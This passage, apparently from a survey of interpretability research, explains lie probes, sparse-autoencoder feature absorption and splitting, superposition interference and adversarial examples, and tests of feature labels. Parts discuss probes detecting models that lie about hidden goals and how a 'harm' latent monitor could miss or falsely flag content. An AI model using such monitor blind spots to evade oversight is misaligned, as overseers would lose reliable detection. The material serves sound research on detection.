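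Varying many features of the examples at once can break correlations that nobody has identified. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with 28 families of transcripts. They also included replies that the model hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a cue. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording can't explain this result, though it comes from a single pair of models.

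*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) searches for the disagreements automatically in image and text classifiers. It trains one network with several outputs, which must all fit the labelled examples but disagree with one another on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. A person then labels a few of the inputs that best separate the outputs, and keeps the output that gets them right. When an irrelevant property matched the label on every training example, four labels chosen this way gave better results than two standard methods of further training did with 128 labels.

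This doesn't require a list of confounders, but the candidate labels must differ on some of the unlabelled inputs, and a person must be able to label those inputs. In the vault example, nobody can label the scenes on which the candidate labels differ, because people can't see the tampering.

Mallen and colleagues used a method that doesn't require such labels. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any later input whose pattern of outputs was unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. A flag is a reason to distrust the model's answer, though it doesn't reveal the correct one. However, all of Bob's prompts contained the same name, which may have made them easier to recognise than deception with no fixed trigger.

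## Feature splitting and feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

Some lie probes failed because their training labels agreed with a confounder. An SAE can't fail this way because it trains without labels. But its training rewards using few latents, which can leave a latent inactive on inputs that clearly fit its description.

### Splitting

A small dictionary may have one latent for "math". A larger dictionary trained on the same activations may replace it with separate latents for algebra, geometry and other branches. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in Gemma Scope, a set of open SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. One latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

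Splitting like this is often harmless, because each latent can have an accurate label and a researcher who wants to detect the letter in either form can use both. To find such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

Some splits don't follow a distinction that people would recognise. Shi and colleagues describe a study of GPT-2 small by Makelov and colleagues, in which a two-valued property of word position was spread over at least ten latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Makelov and colleagues also drew synthetic data from two clusters, so the right number of features was two, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. A split is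 therefore weak evidence that the model itself makes the finer distinction.

### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

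In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every word beginning with S except "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT". The model can spell "short", and the probe classified it correctly.

Latent 1085 also carried information about the first letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

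The researchers used ablation, which means switching off a component to see what changes, to test whether the model used this information. They measured the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" cut this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the probe, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

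Chanin and colleagues call it feature absorption when a general latent does not fire on inputs where a more specific one fires in its place. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once the dictionary has latents for those.

### Why training produces the gap

Suppose a model has two features with unit-length directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The activation vector is then $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$.

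The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. An absorbing dictionary keeps $d_1 = w_1$ but merges both directions in its second latent:

$$d_2 = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((w_1 - w_2)\cdot h\bigr), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\sqrt2\, w_2 \cdot h\bigr)$$

When both features are present, $z_1$ is 0 and $z_2$ is $\sqrt 2$, so the reconstruction $\sqrt2\, d_2 = w_1 + w_2$ is exact. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths, since every decoder direction has length 1.

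| Activation vector | Separate latents: $(z_1, z_2)$ | Penalty | Absorbing latents: $(z_1, z_2)$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $w_1 + w_2$ | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, $\sqrt2$) | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |

Absorption lowers the penalty by $2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.59$ on each input with both features. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, the average reduction is $0.05 \times 0.59 \approx 0.029$ per input. If feature 1 occurs on 25% of inputs, the total penalty for the two features falls from 0.30 to 0.27, about 10%, with no loss of accuracy.

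The same holds for any positive strengths $a$ and $b$, because $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} < a + b$, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *C²R*. In SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths, absorption uses one latent where two would otherwise be needed, which frees the other for something else.

Comparing particular dictionaries doesn't show that the best possible one absorbs, as Shi and colleagues point out about a similar proof by Chanin and colleagues. Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with four features, one occurring on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one rare feature occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution.

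The common feature's latent often fires weakly, rather than not at all, when the rare feature is also present. In one run where the common feature's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on an input with both features at full strength, and at 0 when the common feature's strength was 0.75. In another run, the rare feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, and the common latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Whether weak firing counts as a miss depends on the threshold.

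A strong sparsity penalty can also favour the opposite error, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) considers $k$ specific features that are active together, each adding a component of size $\alpha$ to a shared direction. Using only the shared direction becomes cheaper when the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

At the threshold, the reduction in the sparsity penalty from using $k - 1$ fewer latents equals the squared error from leaving out $k$ components. With two active features and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5.

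### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the first-letter task in four steps:

1. Find the latent for a letter, or several if the letter has split.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the linear probe is right.
3. Estimate how much ablating each latent affects the model's spelling of those tokens.
4. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

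The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe classifies ten tokens correctly and the main latent fails to fire on three of them because of absorption, the rate is 30%.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of open SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and SAEs trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Among the Gemma SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token. The highest average rates were about 35%.

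The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores partial gaps and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token. But the researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the data and, as Shi and colleagues note, did not estimate the measure's false positive rate.

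*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* questions whether absorption usually involves a general concept and a special case of it. It analyzes 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one, the main latent for "s" missed 682 tokens beginning with that letter, and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st". The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", so it wasn't simply a special case of "starts with S". About half of the tokens that activated absorbing latents began with a different letter.

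The general latents were often mislabelled too. For each letter, the researchers took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens, and it closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule written to describe it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of 0.55 over the whole vocabulary. "Has the letter near the start" would describe such latents better than "starts with the letter". Some of the apparent gaps may therefore come from a poor label, though a poor label can't explain why latent 6510 skips "short".

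### Why the label leaves out the gap

Latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short", so that token can't be among the examples that activate it most. Sampling from the latent's whole range of activations would also miss it, because that range includes only tokens on which the latent fires. The labeller sees many words that begin with S and writes "starts with S". To include the exception in the label, the labeller would also need to see inputs on which the latent doesn't fire.

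The scoring step could reveal the gap, but only if the test text happens to include "short" or another absorbed word. Label scores can also improve while absorption gets worse. Shi and colleagues report a comparison on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, in which the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The larger dictionary improved the score for automatically written labels in every type of SAE, but it worsened absorption in every type except the Matryoshka SAE.

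If a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, it can lower its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together, a problem researchers call hedging.

### Changing the SAE's design

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are trained to reconstruct the activations with a small first group of latents alone, then with a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. If a general latent in the first group doesn't fire on "short", a specific latent in a later group can't make up for it, because the first group has to reconstruct that token's activation without the later latents.

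C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, penalises latents that point in similar directions. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. The penalty is the square of their cosine similarity, multiplied by the total of the two latents' activation strengths over a batch of inputs. In the two-feature example, the separate directions are at right angles and incur no penalty, while the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general one. An earlier method, OrtSAE, penalises similar directions regardless of activation strength.

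Jin and colleagues compared these designs with Batch TopK, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active. They trained five SAEs of each type on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents. The reconstruction score is 1 if replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than zeroing the activations.

| SAE design | Absorption rate | Reconstruction score | Label score |
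|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 0.931 |

Batch TopK had five times the absorption rate of Matryoshka but the same label score, so comparing label scores would not have revealed the difference. Matryoshka's reconstruction was slightly worse. C²R avoided this problem but took slightly longer to train. Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may also suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

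The ranges for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so these results don't show which is better. The absorption measure may also be noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that most of the six other SAEBench evaluations he tested couldn't reliably distinguish similar SAEs, but he didn't test the absorption measure. Matryoshka's advantage over Batch TopK is much too large for this kind of noise to explain.

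*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Training assigns specific latents to general ones, and a specific latent can fire only if its general latent does. On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and did better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the activations better than both. Their main drawback was more dead latents, which never fire.

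Requiring a general latent to fire whenever a more specific one does can also replace misses with false alarms. Cao and colleagues examined a Tree SAE latent that fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It also fired weakly whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Researchers who judged the hierarchy only by whether the general latent fires whenever the specific one does would classify political parties as a kind of time.

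None of these designs removes every gap. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a prompt switches off some of the latents that were active before. Matryoshka SAEs showed much the same pattern as other SAEs, so absorption probably isn't the main cause.

### Latents that change between dictionaries

A label may also fail to carry over to another SAE of the same model, because SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features. How much they disagree depends on the dictionary and the test. Shi and colleagues report that, for two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, 94% of the first SAE's latents had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

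A close match in direction doesn't mean that two latents fire on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or fire together every time and have directions at right angles, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. They measure agreement in firing by

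$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,z']}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z'^2]}}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the two latents' activations on the same input. In the two-feature example, the general latent has direction $w_1$ with or without absorption, so a comparison of directions gives a perfect match. But one version fires on 25% of inputs and the other on 20%, which gives $\rho = 0.20/\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.20} \approx 0.89$. The missing fifth of its activity is exactly the gap.

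Latents that don't recur across training runs may still be meaningful. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the recurring latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others responded mainly to rare surface patterns in the text. But the non-recurring latents lay in a smaller region of the activation space that did recur, which suggests that each SAE was dividing the same information differently. A researcher who labels one of these latents may be describing a division that another SAE won't make.

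### The dictionary's gap and the model's concept

Gemma had no trouble with "short". It could name the first letter, and the probe could read it from the activations. The gap belongs to the dictionary, so it is no evidence that the model's concept of "starts with S" excludes the word. The information isn't lost from the SAE as a whole either. The amount of feature 1 in the reconstruction is

$$w_1 \cdot \hat h = \sum_i z_i\,(w_1 \cdot d_i)$$

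In the two-feature example, this equals 1 whether feature 1 occurs alone or with feature 2. When both occur, the absorbing latent contributes $\sqrt2 \times \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} = 1$.

Whether absorption is an error is also debatable. Shi and colleagues note that calling a merged latent a mistake requires specifying what the SAE was supposed to recover. If the goal is to describe activations accurately with few active latents, the absorbing dictionary does better. The label would then be wrong, and should be something like "starts with S, except where another latent covers it".

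This is a good defence of the model, and perhaps of the SAE, but it doesn't help someone who uses one latent as a detector. Suppose a platform monitors a "harm" latent and the same dictionary has a latent for nerve agents. If requests involving nerve agents are almost always harmful, the same training pressure favours silencing the "harm" latent on them, and the platform couldn't tell this from the label. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only for first letters, so their rates may not apply to harm, but the derivation requires only that one feature occur mostly alongside another.

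The platform could also monitor the absorbing latents, but it would first have to find them. Latent 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, and its label would be about the word "short". The researchers found it by using the probe to identify words that latent 6510 had missed.

If a probe is available, the platform could use it instead. No Gemma SAE matched the probes at identifying first letters. Shi and colleagues also report tests in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary probes, including when training data were scarce or the inputs changed. But a probe needs labelled examples, which can contain confounders, while an SAE can reveal a concept that nobody thought to label.

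A single latent's firing can still be good evidence that a concept is present, even when its failure to fire is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. In the sparser Gemma SAEs, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall. When one fired, the token usually began with that letter, but the latent missed many other tokens that also began with it. A moderator could use a "harm" latent with the same profile to find texts worth reading, but many harmful texts would go unflagged.

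## Interference between overlapping features

Absorption causes misses, while overlap between feature directions can make a feature fire when its concept is absent. Unlike absorption, the overlap is in the model's own activations, so training another SAE or probe may reduce these errors but can't remove their cause.

### Storing more features than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but models need more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers.

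Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 how a network can manage this. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature values $f$ into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it. Shi and colleagues write the recovered values as

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a list of offsets. When most features were zero on most inputs, training led to superposition.

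Some networks learn to represent three features as directions in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If all three are active at strength 1, the three directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. No decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

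### How much a readout can be wrong

Suppose every feature direction has length 1. Reading feature $j$ by projecting the activation vector onto its direction gives

$$w_j \cdot h(x) = \rho_j(x) + \sum_{i \ne j} \rho_i(x)\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference from other active features, each of which adds its strength weighted by its overlap with feature $j$.

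Suppose a "harm" feature counts as firing when its readout exceeds 0.5, and five other features each overlap with it by 0.12. If all five are active at strength 1 on an input with no harm in it, the readout is 5 × 0.12 = 0.6, so the feature fires and a researcher reading it would record harm.

Five overlaps rarely all have the same sign. If each is equally likely to be 0.12 or −0.12, the typical error is $0.12 \times \sqrt5 \approx 0.27$, which is below the threshold. Only one of the 32 combinations of signs produces the false alarm. The opposite combination produces a miss, because a feature active at strength 1 then has a reading of 0.4.

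An overlap of 0.12 is large for unrelated features, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. A network that stores very many features can't do much better than random. A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that a million directions in 4,096 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0156, however the network arranges them.

With overlaps that small, it takes more active features to produce an error above the threshold. If 100 others are active at strength 1 with random signs, the typical error is about 0.16. If all 100 contributions have the same sign, the error is 1.56, about three times the threshold.

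### Why familiar inputs rarely cause trouble

Interference causes a false alarm only when several overlapping features are active together, with the signs aligned. If each of the five features in the example were active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all five would be active on one input in ten billion.

Real features don't occur independently, but training can adapt to common combinations. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with small networks that represented seven features in two dimensions. When they made certain pairs of features occur together in the training data, the networks learned perpendicular directions for the two features in each pair, so the features didn't interfere with each other. When features occurred independently, the arrangement varied between training runs.

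Networks also learn negative offsets, which hold a feature at zero until its readout is large enough to outweigh them. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that these offsets work only while the total interference stays small. They suggest thinking of ordinary training as reducing the average interference over the training data. A combination of features that never occurs in that data adds nothing to the average, so training doesn't push the network to reduce the interference it would cause.

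A probe can also match a concept on every tested input and differ from it on others. Its weights needn't match the feature's own direction, so a probe trained on 400 texts can learn to avoid overlapping with the features that cause confusion in those texts, but the training gives it no information about other features. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions usually span the space, so any direction the probe learns must overlap with some of them.

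A pesticide safety data sheet might activate features for poisons, body parts, warnings, doses and commands all at once, in a proportion that few other documents share. If each overlaps slightly with "harm", together they could cause a false alarm. A harm feature that responds to lethal doses would produce the same false alarm, so the researcher couldn't tell the two explanations apart from the data sheet alone. If interference is the cause, the false alarm should weaken when she removes any one of the five elements, whereas a harm feature that responds to doses should depend mainly on the dose.

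### How many dimensions a readout needs

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. It gives an idea of how much harder linear readouts find superposition than other methods do. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a million concepts of which 100 are active at once. With $d$ concepts and $k$ active, the required numbers of dimensions grow roughly as

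$$\underbrace{k \ln\frac{d}{k}}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx 920 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{d}{k}}_{\text{linear}} \approx 20{,}000$$

Under the same formulas, a typical hidden size of 4,096 allows a nonlinear method to recover about 545 active concepts and a linear method about 38.

These figures are rough because the theory does not specify the constant factors. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the width the formula gives. In this example, the doubled width is still below 4,096.

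The linear figure is the width at which one linear map can read every concept correctly on every possible combination of 100 concepts. A probe that works on most inputs needs less width, as the random-sign calculation shows. In 4,096 dimensions, linear readouts can therefore be reliable on typical combinations and still fail on some.

A nonlinear method avoids much of the interference by explaining the whole activation vector at once. Given a dictionary $W$ of directions, it searches for a short list of active concepts that adds up to the vector:

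$$\min_{z}\; \tfrac12\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

In the harm example, such a method would account for the whole vector with the five other features and leave "harm" at zero. An SAE minimises a similar quantity during training, but afterwards its encoder makes a single quick estimate for each input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead solve the problem separately for each input, using a standard algorithm called FISTA.

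### Known concepts in new combinations

To test these methods where interference should matter, Barin-Pacela and colleagues made artificial activations from concepts they had chosen, so they knew the right answers. They left some combinations of concepts out of the training data. The simplest case had three concepts in two dimensions. The training data paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test data paired concept 1 with concept 3. The task was to say whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5.

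A linear probe could fit the training data well and fail badly on the new pair for two reasons. First, concept 1 always came with concept 2 in training, so a probe could do well by tracking both. Second, compressing the concepts into fewer dimensions can bend a straight boundary between "concept 1 present" and "concept 1 absent". The training combinations may show only a part of that boundary that looks straight.

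The researchers then increased the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. FISTA with the true dictionary got about 97% of the new combinations right at every size. The activations still contained the answer, so superposition alone doesn't explain why other methods failed. With up to 500 concepts, a version of FISTA that had to learn its own dictionary scored 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAEs didn't consistently beat a probe on the raw activations, and extra training data didn't help them.

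An SAE could fail because its encoder estimates badly or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To find out which, the researchers kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery barely improved, and many of the dictionary's directions pointed well away from the true ones, so they concluded that the dictionary was the main problem. Their own method also failed to learn a good dictionary when there were many concepts. With 5,000 concepts, the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

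An SAE latent whose direction mixes concept 1 with concept 2 can match the label "concept 1" on every training example, because the two concepts occur together there. Interpreting the latent more carefully would not remove the mixture.

All of these failures come from artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks using Gemma-2-2B activations. Their method averaged 95.8%, the raw-activation probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%, but the training and test texts were of the same kind. No public benchmark in ordinary language withholds known combinations of concepts from training, so it is still unknown how often real probes fail this way.

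### Adversarial examples as deliberate interference

An attacker can search for combinations of features that interfere enough to cause errors. Two groups have argued that many adversarial examples work this way. In their account, tiny changes to an input activate many features slightly, and the interference adds up to a large error in one of them.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, each compressing 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often the features were active, because a network stores more features when each is active less often. They measured superposition as the number of features stored per dimension, and vulnerability as how much a small, deliberately chosen change to the input raised the network's error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

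In the reverse experiment, training the networks on attacked inputs made them harder to attack and also reduced superposition. The average interference between features was about twice as large in networks without this training.

Nobody can count the features or set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to measure superposition indirectly. They found that SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately when the classifier had been trained to resist stronger attacks, and took this as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more latents. At the last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. This increase fits the interference account but is weaker evidence for it, because latents can also fire spuriously on unfamiliar inputs, as they did on text with typing errors.

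Stevinson and colleagues made a sharper prediction. In their artificial task, the input contains evidence for each of several classes, and the network must name the class with the most evidence after squeezing everything through a narrow layer. To make the network answer $t$ when the truth is $s$, an attacker should change the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

So the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with the difference between the directions of $s$ and $t$. The attacks that a standard search algorithm found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with 0 for random changes. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction at right angles to the rest, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

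Whether an attack on one network worked on another also depended on the arrangement of directions. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks whose training data had forced the same arrangement, and 5% of the time between networks whose arrangements had been left to chance.

They then trained image classifiers with a narrow last layer. For each attack, they compared the change in the uninvolved classes' scores with the change predicted from the overlaps. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.

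| Numbers in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The prediction was most accurate for the least accurate classifier, so the correlation of 0.89 is weak evidence about good classifiers. But with five numbers, the classifier was nearly as accurate as with ten, and the correlation was still 0.59.

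Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it causes all of them. Their account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who trace adversarial examples to predictive patterns that people can't see. How the network stores such a pattern may affect how easy it is to exploit.

Both studies examine changes chosen because they do damage. They show that harmful combinations can lie close to ordinary inputs, but not how often an unusual text would produce one by accident.

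### The case for readable neurons

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the premise that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that premise. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published example with the right form.

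Cammarata's main evidence is that neurons have become easier to read. The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Many modern neurons can have negative as well as positive outputs, and Cammarata calls each sign a "pole". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary, and he notes that they depend on how many of the weaker activations are counted.

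On this account, a neuron's seemingly unrelated second function usually develops from its first. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron that detects references to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John", but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

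*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a language model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. As with earlier labels, the accuracy test would seldom expose a label that is too broad, because random text contains few near misses.

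### What readable neurons would change

If Cammarata is right, false alarms in a well-labelled neuron should mostly come from related concepts. A researcher who labels a neuron "Titanic" could then guess that steam engines are worth testing, but couldn't guess which unrelated features overlap with it. The researcher would also have less need for an SAE, and so would run into absorption and badly learned dictionaries less often. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described with as few active neurons as SAE latents.

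The neuron results are much less informative about probes, which usually read the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to that stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so the neurons' vectors would have to overlap even if every neuron had one clear job. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that there is something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but none in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. A probe that reads "harm" from the residual stream would therefore still pick up the sum in the interference formula.

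Interference may also come from more sources in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models also have wider residual streams, which allow smaller overlaps between features, so the net effect on interference isn't clear.

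The formula may be too simple. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He found pairs of vectors that steered the model towards two different tasks when added separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. A model that behaves this way could respond wrongly to a new combination of features even if their directions didn't overlap. However, Hewitt searched for these vectors, so, like adversarial examples, they are unrepresentative of ordinary inputs.

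Readable neurons also aren't always good detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to flag harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Most of the neuron evidence concerns strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found the largest effects and the most precise descriptions. Interference between many weakly active features would show up mainly in weak activations, or on inputs that a sample of ordinary text doesn't contain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from and suggested trying others, including gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, tokens known to cause erratic behaviour, and patterns that the model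 has to learn from the prompt.

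## Testing a label by changing the input on purpose

Ordinary text rarely contains the inputs on which a feature and its label disagree, so a researcher has to write such inputs to learn how the feature behaves on them.

A counterfactual test changes one property of a text and keeps the rest as close to the original as possible. Usually the change preserves the labelled property. For example, a threat translated into French is still a threat, so a feature labelled "threat" should fire on both versions. The change can also remove only the labelled property. If a request for help with poisoning a dog becomes a request for help with a poisoned dog, most of the words stay the same, but a "harm" feature should stop firing.

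An adversarial test is a search for inputs on which the feature and the label disagree. A person, a language model or an algorithm proposes inputs, reads the feature's activation on each one, and uses the results to choose the next inputs.

### What a pass and a failure show

A feature that passes a counterfactual test doesn't depend on the changed property, at least in the texts tested. It may still depend on properties that stayed fixed. For example, the "did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed three tests with confounders and failed a fourth.

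A failure shows that the feature responds to something the label leaves out, but only if the altered text has the property the researcher thinks it has. In *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, a reviewer read 100 machine-edited texts that were supposed to keep their original category, and 94 did. With edits of that quality, a feature that matched its label perfectly would seem to fail on about 6% of the texts.

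In an adversarial test, someone searches for inputs on which the feature and its label disagree. Finding one proves that a mismatch exists, but not that mismatches are common. If the search finds none, that shows only that this searcher found no mismatch with that amount of effort, and a search with little effort can miss mismatches even in a badly labeled feature.

### One language in two scripts

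Serbian suits counterfactual tests because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert between the scripts without losing anything, so a researcher can change the script while keeping the language, words and meaning the same.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences from a collection of professionally translated news, instructional and travel writing. Each sentence came in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected them where needed. Karne then ran all the versions through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE latents fired at the end of each sentence.

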